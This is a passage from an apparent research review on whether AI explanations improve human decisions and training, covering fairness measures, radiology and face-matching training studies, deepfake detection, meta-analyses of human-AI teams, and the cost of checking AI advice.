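Even when calculated correctly, measures of bias can conflict, as they did for the invented face detector. In the loan data, 40 out of 100 women and 60 out of 100 men repaid on time. A lender with perfect foresight would accept exactly those people and make no errors in either group, but parity would be 0.67, as low as for the biased model. To accept 50 women and 50 men, the lender would have to approve at least ten women who would not repay on time and turn down at least ten men who would. Parity would then be 1, but 17% of the men who would have repaid on time would be refused a loan, compared with none of the women who would have done so.

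Which lender is fairer depends partly on why the women had a worse repayment record. Goyal and colleagues created the difference to simulate historically biased data, and if the records are biased, matching them is a poor standard for fairness. If the difference is real, accepting men and women at equal rates harms the men who are turned down and the women who take on loans they cannot repay on time.

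Whether explanations appear to help also depends on the measure. When the model used gender, explanations lowered parity by 0.13 but raised estimated accuracy by four percentage points, because being more pessimistic about women was often accurate in these data. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing the results could present the explanations as either harmful or helpful.

Researchers therefore need to choose one main measure before the experiment and explain why it suits the decision. If the main harm is that qualified people miss out on loans, they could compare how often lenders wrongly reject qualified men and women. They should also decide beforehand how to combine participants' results and how many decisions each person will make. Daish and colleagues tested five measures for both sex and race and corrected for the number of tests, which protects well against a chance result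 on one of them. This correction could not account for the unequal numbers of decisions, which affected all ten gaps in the same direction.

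## Do people trained with AI explanations perform better once the AI is gone?

Reviewers, clinicians and loan officers may have an AI to help with every decision, but trainees have to do the task well after the AI and its explanations are gone. An explanation can help them if it teaches something that applies to new cases. For example, a trainee baggage screener might learn from a series of heatmaps that a knife seen edge-on looks like a thin dark line in an X-ray image. She could then find more knives without the AI.

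To find out whether this happens, researchers have to measure unaided performance. An experiment with baggage screeners would have four steps:

1. Everyone judges a set of X-ray images without help. This is the pretest.
2. Researchers randomly assign the trainees to three kinds of practice on the same images: without AI, with the AI's verdicts, or with the verdicts and heatmaps.
3. Everyone judges new images without the AI.
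4. Some weeks later, everyone judges another set of new images without the AI.

The effect of the explanation is the difference in performance at the third step between trainees who practised with heatmaps and those who saw only verdicts. The images have to be new because trainees may remember the answers to old ones. The delayed test matters because trainees may forget what they learned.

### Why scores with the AI do not measure learning

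Trainees can score well during practice just by copying the AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) measured a milder form of this problem with logic puzzles. The 124 participants had to put six objects in an order that satisfied five rules. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to an AI, and then alone again. Each request to the AI revealed the position of one object and deducted a fraction of a point. The AI was always right but gave no explanations.

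The researchers scored people by how many objects they placed correctly per minute, and used scores from the middle phase to predict scores in the last phase. On average, the predictions were 0.22 too high for people who had asked the AI for help and 0.15 too low for everyone else. An instructor who judged people by their scores with the AI available would therefore have overrated those who used it.

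It is less clear that the AI held back learning. People who had asked for help did worse in the last phase than people who had not (3.42 objects per minute against 3.86), but people who find the puzzles hard are probably more likely to ask, so it is fairer to compare the randomly assigned groups. Between the first and last phases, scores rose by 1.95 in the group without the AI, 1.66 in the group that paid a high price for each request, and 1.32 in the group that paid a low price. The difference between the no-AI and low-price groups was not significant at the 5% level, even in a one-sided test. All three groups were about equally accurate at the end, but the low-price group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the no-AI group.

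Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent more of the middle phase working alone improved more, but how often they asked the AI for help did not predict improvement. Participants chose how long to think before asking, so the first result may partly reflect existing differences between them. It still suggests that researchers should record how people use an AI during training as well as how often.

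### Learning to diagnose lung cancer

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at a teaching hospital in China that tested unaided performance. In them, 576 medical trainees with no radiology experience learned to tell malignant from benign lung nodules on CT scans. Everyone attended a one-hour lecture, watched a 25-minute video workshop on ten real cases, and then diagnosed 30 scans. Half of the scans showed cancers that surgery had confirmed, and the other half showed nodules that had not changed significantly in three years.

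In the AI version of the workshop, each case came with a green outline around the nodule, the AI's estimated probability of cancer, and seven measured features, such as volume, density and composition. In the other version, the same instructor covered the same cases without any of this. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans that participants diagnosed.

The first experiment had 336 participants in four equal groups, which differed in whether people had the AI in the workshop and whether they had it while diagnosing the 30 scans. The last column of the table below is calculated from the other two.

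| AI in the workshop | AI during diagnosis | Accuracy | Cancers caught | Benign nodules called cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% | 78.8% | 43% |
| Yes | No | 71.0% | 74.7% | 33% |
| No | Yes | 75.5% | 70.6% | 20% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% | 83.2% | 21% |

The first two rows show whether people learned. Training with the AI raised unaided accuracy by 3.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 6.3). People became slightly better at telling the two kinds of nodule apart. Their sensitivity (d′), calculated from group averages, was about 1.11 after training with the AI and 0.97 after training without it. They also became less inclined to diagnose cancer. They raised fewer false alarms, but the share of cancers they caught fell by 4.1 percentage points, which could be due to chance. If that fall is real and missing a cancer is more than about two and a half times as bad as a false alarm,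 the training did more harm than good on these scans.

Training with the AI also helped people who still had it afterwards. They rejected 15.5% of its correct classifications, compared with 22.8% among people who had trained without it. They were no better at rejecting its wrong ones, which both groups did about two-thirds of the time. He and colleagues do report an improvement in rejecting wrong classifications, but only when they count the AI as diagnosing cancer at a probability of 95% or more. Under that rule, someone who sees a malignant nodule marked "80%" and diagnoses cancer counts as having overruled a mistaken AI, although most people would say she had followed it.

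The second experiment, with 240 new participants, tested two other uses of the AI. One group trained without it and then had its full help on only the first 15 scans. Another trained in the workshop with a reduced version, which showed the outline and the probability but not the seven features, and then diagnosed every scan without the AI. The researchers compared both groups with one that never had the AI, using only the last 15 scans, which everyone diagnosed unaided.

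Early practice with the AI raised later unaided accuracy from 77.8% to 87.7%. The novices who had this practice also caught a share of cancers 10.3 percentage points higher, so the gain did not come from greater reluctance to diagnose cancer. The effect is remarkably large for 15 practice scans. Without the AI, these novices scored higher than the AI had over all 30 scans, although the last 15 may have been easier than average.

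The result is also unusual because the AI had given the trainees complete answers. He and colleagues contrast it with an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which students who had used GPT for full solutions to mathematics problems did worse once they lost access. They suggest that their own trainees learned because they could still see the scan, had to make the diagnosis themselves and could win a prize for accuracy. While they had the AI, the trainees rejected 76% of its wrong classifications and 14% of its correct ones, so they were not copying it blindly.

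### Confidence and shared mistakes

Trainees also need to know how far to trust their own judgment, and combining several people's judgments is more useful when those people make different mistakes. To measure both, He and colleagues compared each person's average confidence with their accuracy and calculated how often a majority of three people from the same group would be right. The figures below cover only the groups that worked unaided.

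| Earlier help from the AI | Accuracy of one person | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Accuracy of three by majority | The same if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: none | 67.8% | 13.6 points | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| First experiment: full version in workshop | 71.0% | 10.2 points | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Second experiment: none | 77.8% | 9.3 points | 82.1% | 87.4% |
| Second experiment: full version on first 15 scans | 87.7% | 6.6 points | 93.2% | 95.8% |
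| Second experiment: reduced version in workshop | 82.4% | 9.6 points | 86.1% | 91.9% |

Confidence came closer to accuracy after training or practice with the full version of the AI, but not after training with the reduced version.

The majority vote of three people was always less accurate than it would have been if their errors were independent, partly because a difficult scan is difficult for everyone. The shortfall grew slightly after AI training, from 5.1 to 6.4 points in the first experiment. He and colleagues conclude that training with an AI makes people reason more alike, so a second opinion is less valuable. This is a reasonable concern for a laboratory that trains all its examiners with one system, but the effect here was small, and three AI-trained people were still 2.8 points more accurate than three people trained without it. Early practice with the AI halved the shortfall.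 Perhaps people who compare their own diagnosis with the AI's keep more of their own approach than people who watch a video of worked cases.

### Did the explanations do the teaching?

These experiments show that people can learn from an AI, but not that they learn from its explanations. Unlike the ordinary workshop, the AI workshop gave participants the AI's probability, which is advice rather than an explanation, as well as an outline showing where to look and seven features describing what is there. Any of the three could have produced the gain of 3.2 points.

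The group with the reduced version comes closest to separating them. Its unaided accuracy was 4.7 points higher than that of people who never had the AI (95% interval 0.7 to 8.6). He and colleagues describe this effect as smaller than the one with the full version and suggest that removing the features may have weakened the training. But the accuracy difference was larger with the reduced version than with the full one, which had a difference of 3.2 points. The score that combines accuracy with confidence rose by 12.8 points with the reduced version and 20.5 with the full one, but the reduced version was scored on half as many scans, so its effect per scan was also larger.

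The results also don't show that the features made the training worse. The two gains come from different experiments, and the groups without AI scored ten points apart, probably because the later scans were easier or because people had practised on the first 15. The intervals for the two gains also overlap almost completely. People's confidence was closer to their accuracy after the full version, so the features may have taught them something about when to be sure, but that comparison is also between different experiments.

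No two groups differed only in whether they saw the seven features. Comparing two such groups in the same workshop would answer the question. A third group could see the probability without the outline, because much of what the novices learned may have come from being shown where the nodule was. A novice who cannot find the nodule will learn little from the rest of the display.

### Experiments that vary the explanation

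Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) compared training with and without heatmaps in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*. Online participants learned to recognise five species of butterfly, three conditions of the retina, or three handwritten Chinese characters. They saw 20 images one at a time, chose an answer for each and were then shown the correct one. Some also briefly saw a heatmap over the image, showing which parts had led a neural network to the correct category. Everyone then classified 20 new images without heatmaps or feedback. About 40 people took part in each version.

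| Material | Accuracy on new images after learning from correct answers | After learning from correct answers and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 65.2% | 67.3% |
| Retinal scans | 51.1% | 62.6% |
| Chinese characters | 47.1% | 58.9% |

These are gains in unaided performance, and only the heatmaps or chance can explain them. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for each difference would extend about nine points either way. The two larger gains would then be distinguishable from chance, but the gain for butterflies would not. The researchers attribute the good results on retinal scans to the images' neat alignment and plain backgrounds, which let the heatmaps highlight the signs of disease.

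Mac Aodha and colleagues also wrote a program to choose the images. It simulates a learner who holds one of 100 possible rules and tends to drop it when it gives a wrong answer. At each step, the program picks the image expected to reduce the learner's errors most, favouring typical examples and heatmaps with a few sharply marked regions. Using the program raised accuracy on retinal scans to 72.4% but lowered it to 46.4% on the characters. Every learner saw the same sequence, and the fourth image was a very unusual version of the character they had just seen. Accuracy on the characters rose to 65.4% when the researchers rebuilt the program's measure of similarity from people's judgments of which characters looked alike and rated the clarity of the heatmaps by hand.

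The heatmaps in this experiment always explained the correct answer, because the researchers computed them from the known label. An AI that trainees use on real cases will sometimes be wrong, and its heatmap will then highlight features that support the wrong answer.

Explanations that come with AI advice have a weaker record as teaching material. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which recommendations with explanations did not improve people's own decisions, even though the explanations contained facts they could have learned. One possible reason is that people take the recommendation and skim the explanation. Another, suspected by Buçinca and colleagues, is that most explanations list every reason for the AI's choice without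 addressing what the reader has misunderstood.

In the experiment, 628 people had to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The AI recommends pilates. The ordinary explanation is that pilates suits her fitness, goals and preferences. The contrastive explanation is that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. To produce the contrastive explanation, the system uses a second model to predict what most people would choose. The system then works out how that exercise differs from the AI's recommendation, and a language model turns the differences into text.

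People who had seen these contrastive explanations improved their own decisions significantly more than people who had seen ordinary ones, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. Another group chose first and then saw their choice compared with the AI's. They learned about as much, but felt less competent and less in control. People learned less when the system compared the AI's choice with a random exercise instead of the predicted one, but this difference was only marginally significant, so part of the benefit may come from seeing any two options compared.

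This is good evidence that the content of an explanation affects how much people learn. No group saw recommendations without an explanation, so the study can't show whether explanations teach more than recommendations alone. It also covered only short-term learning.

People may also be able to learn things from an AI that no human teacher knows. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested this with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. The researchers extracted concepts from the program's internal workings, found positions that illustrated each one, and used them to teach four top grandmasters. All four got better at solving such positions. The result is interesting because players at this level have little left to learn from ordinary teaching. But the study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come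 from practice with an unfamiliar type of position. Four people are also too few to estimate the size of the benefit.

### Explanations with feedback

Participants in the heatmap experiment learned after each image whether they had been right. This feedback may be essential, because a trainee who never learns the true answer cannot tell whether the features in an explanation are reliable signs of that answer.

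Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, examined the effect of feedback in 74 earlier studies of people working with AI. Only ten of the studies gave any participants feedback by telling them the correct answers as they went along. The researchers compared people working with AI to the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. In studies with explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48). With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, but the interval includes zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

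The pattern fits the idea that people have to check explanations against the truth before they can use them well, but it is weak evidence about training. None of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. Only 24 of the 370 results in the analysis combined explanations with feedback. All the results concern performance with the AI present. As Berger and colleagues point out, feedback can teach people when to trust an AI, which doesn't help them once the AI is gone.

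Feedback is also harder to get at work than in a laboratory. A baggage screener usually finds out if she has stopped a harmless bag, but she may never learn about a knife she missed. A control room operator watching for rare faults may wait months for an informative case. Both would have to learn from prepared cases with known answers, and explanations would be most useful where they helped trainees learn more from each case.

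### Teaching people to compare faces

Some of the best evidence on training for forensic skills comes from lessons that people wrote without AI, and it shows what an explanation would have to teach. In *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy* (2021), Towler, Keshwa and colleagues taught novices to decide whether two photographs show the same person. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that professional facial examiners were 89% accurate on such a task and novices 78%. The examiners relied mostly on ears and facial marks such as scars and moles, while novices paid more attention to the eyes and the shape of the face.

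The lesson, which took about six minutes, taught people to compare faces feature by feature and rely on ears and facial marks, using examples with those features highlighted. A second group had the same kind of lesson about the mouth and face shape, which had been the least informative features for examiners. A control group read about resolving conflicts. In the larger of two experiments, 121 people recruited online judged different pairs of faces before and after the lesson, with these results for good-quality photographs.

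| Lesson | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share who said the lesson helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears and facial marks | 81% | 86% | 91% |
| Mouth and face shape | 81% | 74% | 86% |
| Resolving conflicts | 79% | 76% | 31% |

The good lesson closed roughly half of the gap between novices and examiners. The improvement came from pairs that showed different people, so it would help reviewers catch a face recognition system's false matches. Participants became better at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, rather than just answering "different" more often. A smaller experiment with 60 students produced a similar gain on a harder test. When one photograph in each pair was low quality, like security camera footage, the lesson did not significantly improve overall accuracy, presumably because ears and moles are hard to see in such photographs.

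The bad lesson made people significantly worse, yet almost as many of them thought it had helped, so trainees' opinions would have been useless for choosing between the two lessons. The result also shows the risk of learning from an AI that relies on the wrong features or leaves out important ones. For example, a trainee who learned what to look at from the face recognition heatmaps that Williford and colleagues examined might neglect scars and moles. She could learn more from a contrastive explanation, such as that two faces look alike around the eyes but have different ears.

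Towler and colleagues note that professional courses in face identification usually last a day or more and do not improve accuracy, possibly because they do not teach which features to prioritise. Experience alone may not be enough either. In *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022) tested how well hundreds of border guards, document examiners and other professionals from more than 40 countries could spot morphs, which are blends of two faces that let two people share one passport. Even experienced professionals missed a sizeable number of morphs and did worse than the four algorithms in the study.

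A little training might help people detect morphs, but the evidence that Godage and colleagues describe is indirect. In an experiment by Robertson and colleagues, 28 people who had not heard of morphs accepted 68% of 50/50 blends of two faces as a match for one of them. In a second experiment, 42 people learned about morphs, got tips for recognising them and could answer "morph" as well as "match" or "mismatch". Robertson and colleagues concluded that brief exposure might improve detection. But the warning, the extra answer option and the change of participants could each have made a difference without the tips.

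### Teaching people to spot deepfakes

Written tips seem to do little to help people spot deepfakes. Somoray and Miller (2023), in *Providing detection strategies to improve human detection of deepfakes*, gave about half of their 454 participants a list of ten strategies from the MIT Media Lab, such as checking whether the skin on the cheeks and forehead looks too smooth or too wrinkly. Everyone then judged 20 videos, half of them fake. People with the tips were right 61% of the time and people without them 60%. The published statistics give a 95% interval of about −1 to +4 points for the difference, which rules out a large benefit. The control group might have picked up some of the advice, since a few participants shared strategies in comments on the social media posts advertising the study.

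The tips differed from the successful lesson on faces in ways that could matter. They covered ten things to check without singling out the most informative ones, and they included no practice. The videos people had to judge were difficult fakes, and nobody had shown that these defects were visible in them. The more successful course by Guo, Jia and colleagues taught the defects of one generator. A detector's explanations could in principle supply such lessons for each new generator, as long as they name defects people can see.

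Telling people the correct answers might work better than giving them tips. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) had 110 people judge 40 videos with sound and told them after each one whether it was real. The participants then judged the same videos again in a different order, and later repeated both rounds with 40 videos from another collection. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on the first set and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the second. The share of fakes they caught rose by about 10 and 15 percentage points, while the share of real videos they called fake hardly changed.

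Since people had already seen the correct answers, they could have achieved this by remembering individual videos. Even with that advantage, they corrected only about half of their mistakes and changed about a fifth of their correct answers to wrong ones. The study also had no comparison group that judged the videos twice without feedback.

Accuracy at the start of the second set is a rough test of whether the practice carried over to new videos. By then, everyone had made 80 judgments with feedback. They were 59.5% accurate when they first saw the new videos, about the same as the 60% that Somoray and Miller found among people without tips, who judged other videos from the same collection. The comparison is imprecise because the two studies used different people and videos, but it gives no sign that feedback alone had taught people to recognise deepfakes.

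## Why do explanations help in some tasks and not in others?

In the experiments on forensic review, bias detection and operator training, explanations sometimes helped, sometimes made no difference and sometimes did harm. Small samples and weak designs account for part of this variation. The rest may come from real differences between tasks, explanations and people.

### The overall record

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effects from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone or the AI alone by 0.23. Explanations made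 almost no difference to either figure.

| | Number of effects | Compared with people alone (95% interval) | Compared with the better of the two alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanation | 142 | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| AI without explanation | 228 | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to pay less attention to explanations. But this table largely compares different experiments, so it is weaker evidence than random assignment. If researchers tend to add explanations in tasks where AI advice is less helpful, the comparison would hide a real benefit. An average near zero can also hide effects in opposite directions, such as the gain from heatmaps for hotel reviews and the small loss from one type of highlighting for beer reviews. In the meta-analysis, about 94% of the variation in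 how much AI helped people came from real differences between the effects rather than sampling error.

By contrast, a newer analysis by the same team, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found that people gained more from the AI when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The team used AI agents to search for experiments with generative AI and extract 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Explanations may have become more useful because a language model's written reasons, unlike a heatmap, can contain facts that the reader lacks. However, the researchers tested many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe this part of the analysis as exploratory. Experiments with explanations may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to the explanations.

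Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, made the comparison within one experiment. They randomly assigned 300 online participants to work alone, with an AI's prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. Half the participants judged whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and the other half judged whether people had a high income. The explanation was an "anchor", a short set of conditions under which the model almost always makes the same prediction, whatever the other features are. Everyone judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether they were right.

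The AI predicted incomes correctly about 84% of the time and reoffending about 69% of the time. Its predictions made people more accurate on incomes, but adding the rule made no significant difference (p = 0.28). On reoffending, accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups. People followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, with or without the rule.

The experiment could easily have missed a three-point gain in accuracy, because each group had only 50 people. If individual accuracy varied as much in every group as it did among people judging defendants alone, the 95% interval for a difference between groups would extend almost four points either way. Alufaisan and colleagues say that a lack of statistical power does not explain the result, but that is true only for large benefits.

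Some researchers suspect that explanations help only with material that people find intuitive, such as photographs of food or hotel reviews. This fits their results, but it leaves open what makes an explanation of such material useful.

### Explanations that persuade

Explanations may mainly make people agree with the AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues noted that explanations had improved results only in studies where the AI alone was more accurate than both people and the best human-AI team. In such cases, as with the hotel reviews, people become more accurate by following the AI more often. The researchers therefore chose three tasks in which people and the AI were about equally good: the beer and book reviews, and questions from a law school admission test. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not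 improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

Simple arithmetic shows when such persuasion pays. In a task with two possible answers,

change in accuracy = a × r − (1 − a) × w

where a is the share of advice that is right, r is the rise in how often people follow correct advice, and w is the rise in how often they follow wrong advice.

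The AI in the review tasks was right 84% of the time, so accuracy would have improved if explanations had raised agreement with correct and wrong advice by the same number of percentage points. But people who can already do the task agree with most of the correct advice, so explanations can't raise that agreement much. If agreement rises by one point for correct advice and six points for wrong advice, the gain and loss in accuracy nearly cancel. Persuasion therefore helps most when the AI is usually right and people reject much of its correct advice, as they did with the hotel reviews.

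A person who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have reached it independently rather than been persuaded. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) describes a better measure by Schemmer and colleagues, which requires people to answer before they see the advice. Researchers then count how often people switch from a wrong answer to correct advice, and how often they keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, explanations of which features mattered increased switches to correct advice but did not significantly change how often people kept their correct answers.

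Persuasion cannot be the only effect of explanations, because some help people reject wrong advice. In the email experiment by Bogani and colleagues, the list of detected features helped people do this. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people resisted wrong advice better with photographs of similar plates than with lists of ingredients. If both types only made the advice more persuasive, the lists must have done so more than the photographs, and that difference would still need explaining.

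### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that over-reliance is a choice. People compare the effort of checking an answer with what they stand to lose by accepting a wrong one. A simple version of the rule is to check if

q × L > c

where q is the probability that the advice is wrong, L is the loss from accepting wrong advice, and c is the cost of checking it.

Suppose people earn ten cents each time they correctly say whether a maze has a way through, and an AI suggests an answer. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking its answer is worth two cents on average. Someone who values her time at 0.3 cents per second would not spend a minute solving the maze, because that costs her 18 cents. But if the AI draws its path on the maze, she can trace it in five seconds for 1.5 cents, so checking is worthwhile.

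The researchers tested this idea in five studies with mazes and found that over-reliance fell when explanations made checking the AI's answer easier than doing the task. According to Casolin and colleagues' summary, explanations that were easier to understand reduced over-reliance, and people used explanations more when better performance earned them more money. Because the researchers deliberately varied the difficulty and the rewards, these results are better evidence of a cause than comparisons between unrelated experiments.

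The effort of checking may also explain why explanations had so little effect in the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues. To check a rule about a defendant's age and previous offences, a participant would have to know how often such defendants reoffend, which is most of the original task. People did not take significantly longer to decide when they had a rule to read. The researchers could classify the comments about strategy from 135 people who had AI help, and 80 of them said they had used the data and did not mention the AI.

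An explanation can be easy to understand but hard to check against the case. Casolin and colleagues randomly assigned 274 people to see AI advice alone or with important features, similar examples or both. None of the explanations improved reliance compared with advice alone. Examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on wrong advice. The example photographs in the food experiment may have worked better because anyone can tell churros from sweet potato fries by looking at them.

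Under this rule, the more accurate an AI is, the less reason people have to check it. If the maze AI were wrong only 5% of the time, checking would be worth half a cent, too little to justify even tracing the drawn path. Raising the payment to 40 cents would make checking worthwhile again. Mistakes in forensic work have far more serious consequences, but a reviewer with a long queue may not bear them herself.

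### Does an explanation have to let people verify the advice?

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Showing how the AI reached the answer is not enough. A path drawn through a maze, an example used in Microsoft's design advice page *Verification-focused explanations*, lets a person check the answer. A list of reasons for predicting that a defendant will reoffend does not, because it cannot show what the defendant will do. Fok and Weld conclude that most tasks do not allow easy verification with any method of explanation. If so, better heatmaps would help little in those tasks.

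Guo, Ustun and Hullman reply that verifiability amounts to usefulness only if the explanation directly reveals the truth about the case. In their view, the argument ignores what an explanation conveys in combination with the advice, the case itself and anything else the person knows. They model someone who has the right beliefs but sometimes fails to choose the best action. An explanation can help this person estimate how likely the advice is to be right, and the estimate determines how much weight to give it:

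decision = own decision × P(advice is wrong) + advice × P(advice is right)

Information about an AI can help people without their having to verify any particular answer. Even a statement of the AI's overall accuracy, which is the same for every case, can help them decide when to rely on their own knowledge.

A hypothetical case shows how the two positions differ. A detector labels photographs as fake or authentic, and its explanation shows whether each verdict rested mainly on the skin or on the background. The reviewer knows whether each photograph came from a studio or a phone. Studios retouch skin, so verdicts based on skin are unreliable for studio photographs. Phones blur backgrounds, so verdicts based on the background are unreliable for phone photographs. Each combination of photograph source and verdict basis makes up a quarter of the cases, and the reviewer's own errors are unrelated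 to the detector's.

| Source | Verdict rests on | Verdict is right | Reviewer alone is right | Better choice when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studio | Skin | 60% | 70% | Own judgment |
| Studio | Background | 90% | 70% | Verdict |
| Phone | Skin | 90% | 70% | Verdict |
| Phone | Background | 60% | 70% | Own judgment |

The explanation is worthless on its own, because verdicts based on skin and on the background are each right 75% of the time. The source is worthless on its own for the same reason. Without the explanation, the reviewer's best policy is to follow every verdict, which gives 75% accuracy. With both pieces of information, she can follow the reliable verdicts and use her own judgment on the rest, which gives

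½ × 90% + ½ × 70% = 80%

This is better than either the detector or the reviewer alone, but she never verifies a verdict. She is still wrong on a fifth of the photographs and cannot tell which ones.

If verifying means showing that this particular answer is right, as with the maze, the case is a counterexample to Fok and Weld's claim. They could answer that the reviewer has verified the advice in a looser sense, since she has learned how far to trust it. But with that definition, their claim means little more than that useful explanations help people decide when to follow advice.

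Fok and Weld are mainly concerned with complementary performance, where people and AI together do better than either alone, so the random heatmap in the hotel experiment is a less serious problem for them. It raised people's accuracy without letting them verify anything, but they remained far less accurate than the AI alone.

The strict condition may still be a good practical guide, because the reviewer in the invented case has to know the reliability figures and real reviewers rarely do. An experiment could randomly assign people to see the explanation or not, and to learn the figures in the table or not. If people who got both approached 80%, verification would be unnecessary in practice as well as in theory. If they stayed near 75%, people would probably need explanations they can check case by case.

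### Heatmaps in a factory and in radiology

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the strongest results in favour of explanations. Its two experiments tested heatmaps with people who do similar work for a living. In both, one randomly assigned group saw an AI's score from 0 to 100, and the other saw the same score with a heatmap. Neither experiment had an unaided group or a placebo.

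The first experiment took place at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. The 48 workers in the analysis had 35 minutes to inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect such as a missing component. They all also saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison. In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion. The researchers mainly measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on images with and without a defect or lesion.

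| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Both gains in balanced accuracy were statistically significant, and the heatmaps did not slow anyone down. Almost three-quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

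The factory workers followed more correct advice and rejected more wrong advice, which persuasion alone would not produce. But the AI's published error rates imply that it was wrong on only five of the 200 boards, so the improvement in rejecting wrong advice is based on very few images. About 95% of the gain in ordinary accuracy came from following correct advice more often.

For radiologists, persuasion explains more. They followed the AI more often when it was right and also when it was wrong. The AI was right on about 45 of the 50 X-rays, so the formula for persuasion gives a gain of

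0.9 × 9.7 − 0.1 × 6.9 ≈ 8 points

in ordinary accuracy. With an AI that was right half of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have gained only 1.4 points. The benefit came entirely from fewer false alarms, which fell from about 32% to 23% of healthy X-rays.

### Expertise or location?

A follow-up experiment by Senoner and colleagues casts doubt on their expectation that heatmaps would work because experts can compare them with what they know. They repeated the factory task with online participants who were not experts. Heatmaps raised these participants' balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers, and the share of defects they caught by 11.3 points, compared with 11.0. The differences between the two groups could easily be due to chance. People evidently do not need years of factory experience to recognise a missing component when they can see a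 picture of a complete board next to it.

A simpler explanation is that the heatmaps showed people where to look. The factory heatmaps marked suspected defects directly, as places where a board seemed to differ from a faultless one. Workers typically spent about five seconds on a board with many small parts. With a heatmap, they could compare one spot with the reference picture instead of searching the whole board, so they could check a suspected defect quickly and, in most cases, verify it.

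Knowing where to look helps less when people do not know what to look for, as with a red patch on a generated face. It also helps less when the answer does not depend on one spot, which could be why heatmaps did little for the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, who judged the causes of respiratory failure. Senoner and colleagues instead suggest that those clinicians lost trust because the experiment also showed them biased models. Both reasons are plausible, and the two studies differ in too many ways to tell which is right.

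The heatmaps may also have made the scores easier to interpret. The researchers told participants that scores below 90 suggested a problem, but 85 out of 100 sounds like a good mark. A worker who forgot the threshold could have approved a board with that score, and a bright patch on the heatmap would have prevented the mistake. Some of the benefit might therefore disappear if the comparison group saw a plain verdict of "defective" or "faultless".

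To separate these effects, researchers could give one group only the verdict, a second group the verdict and the heatmap, and a third group the verdict and a box around the largest difference between the board and the reference picture. A program could draw the box without using the AI. If the box helped as much as the heatmap, people would have benefited from knowing the location rather than from an explanation of the model. A fourth group could see a heatmap from another board, to test whether pointing to the right place matters.

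### Conditions that predict a benefit

| Explanations are more likely to help when... | Main evidence | Tested by randomisation? |
|---|---|---|
| checking the advice is much easier than doing the task | Maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues | Yes |
| people gain enough from being right to make checking worthwhile | The same studies | Yes |
| they mark where to look for something people can recognise | Factory and lung-lesion experiments | Partly: the heatmaps were randomised, but the role of location is inferred |
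| the AI is usually right and people reject much of its correct advice | Contrast between the hotel reviews and the beer and book reviews | No, inferred across studies |
| the people using them are experts | Comparison of factory workers with online participants | No, and the comparison across experiments gives little support |
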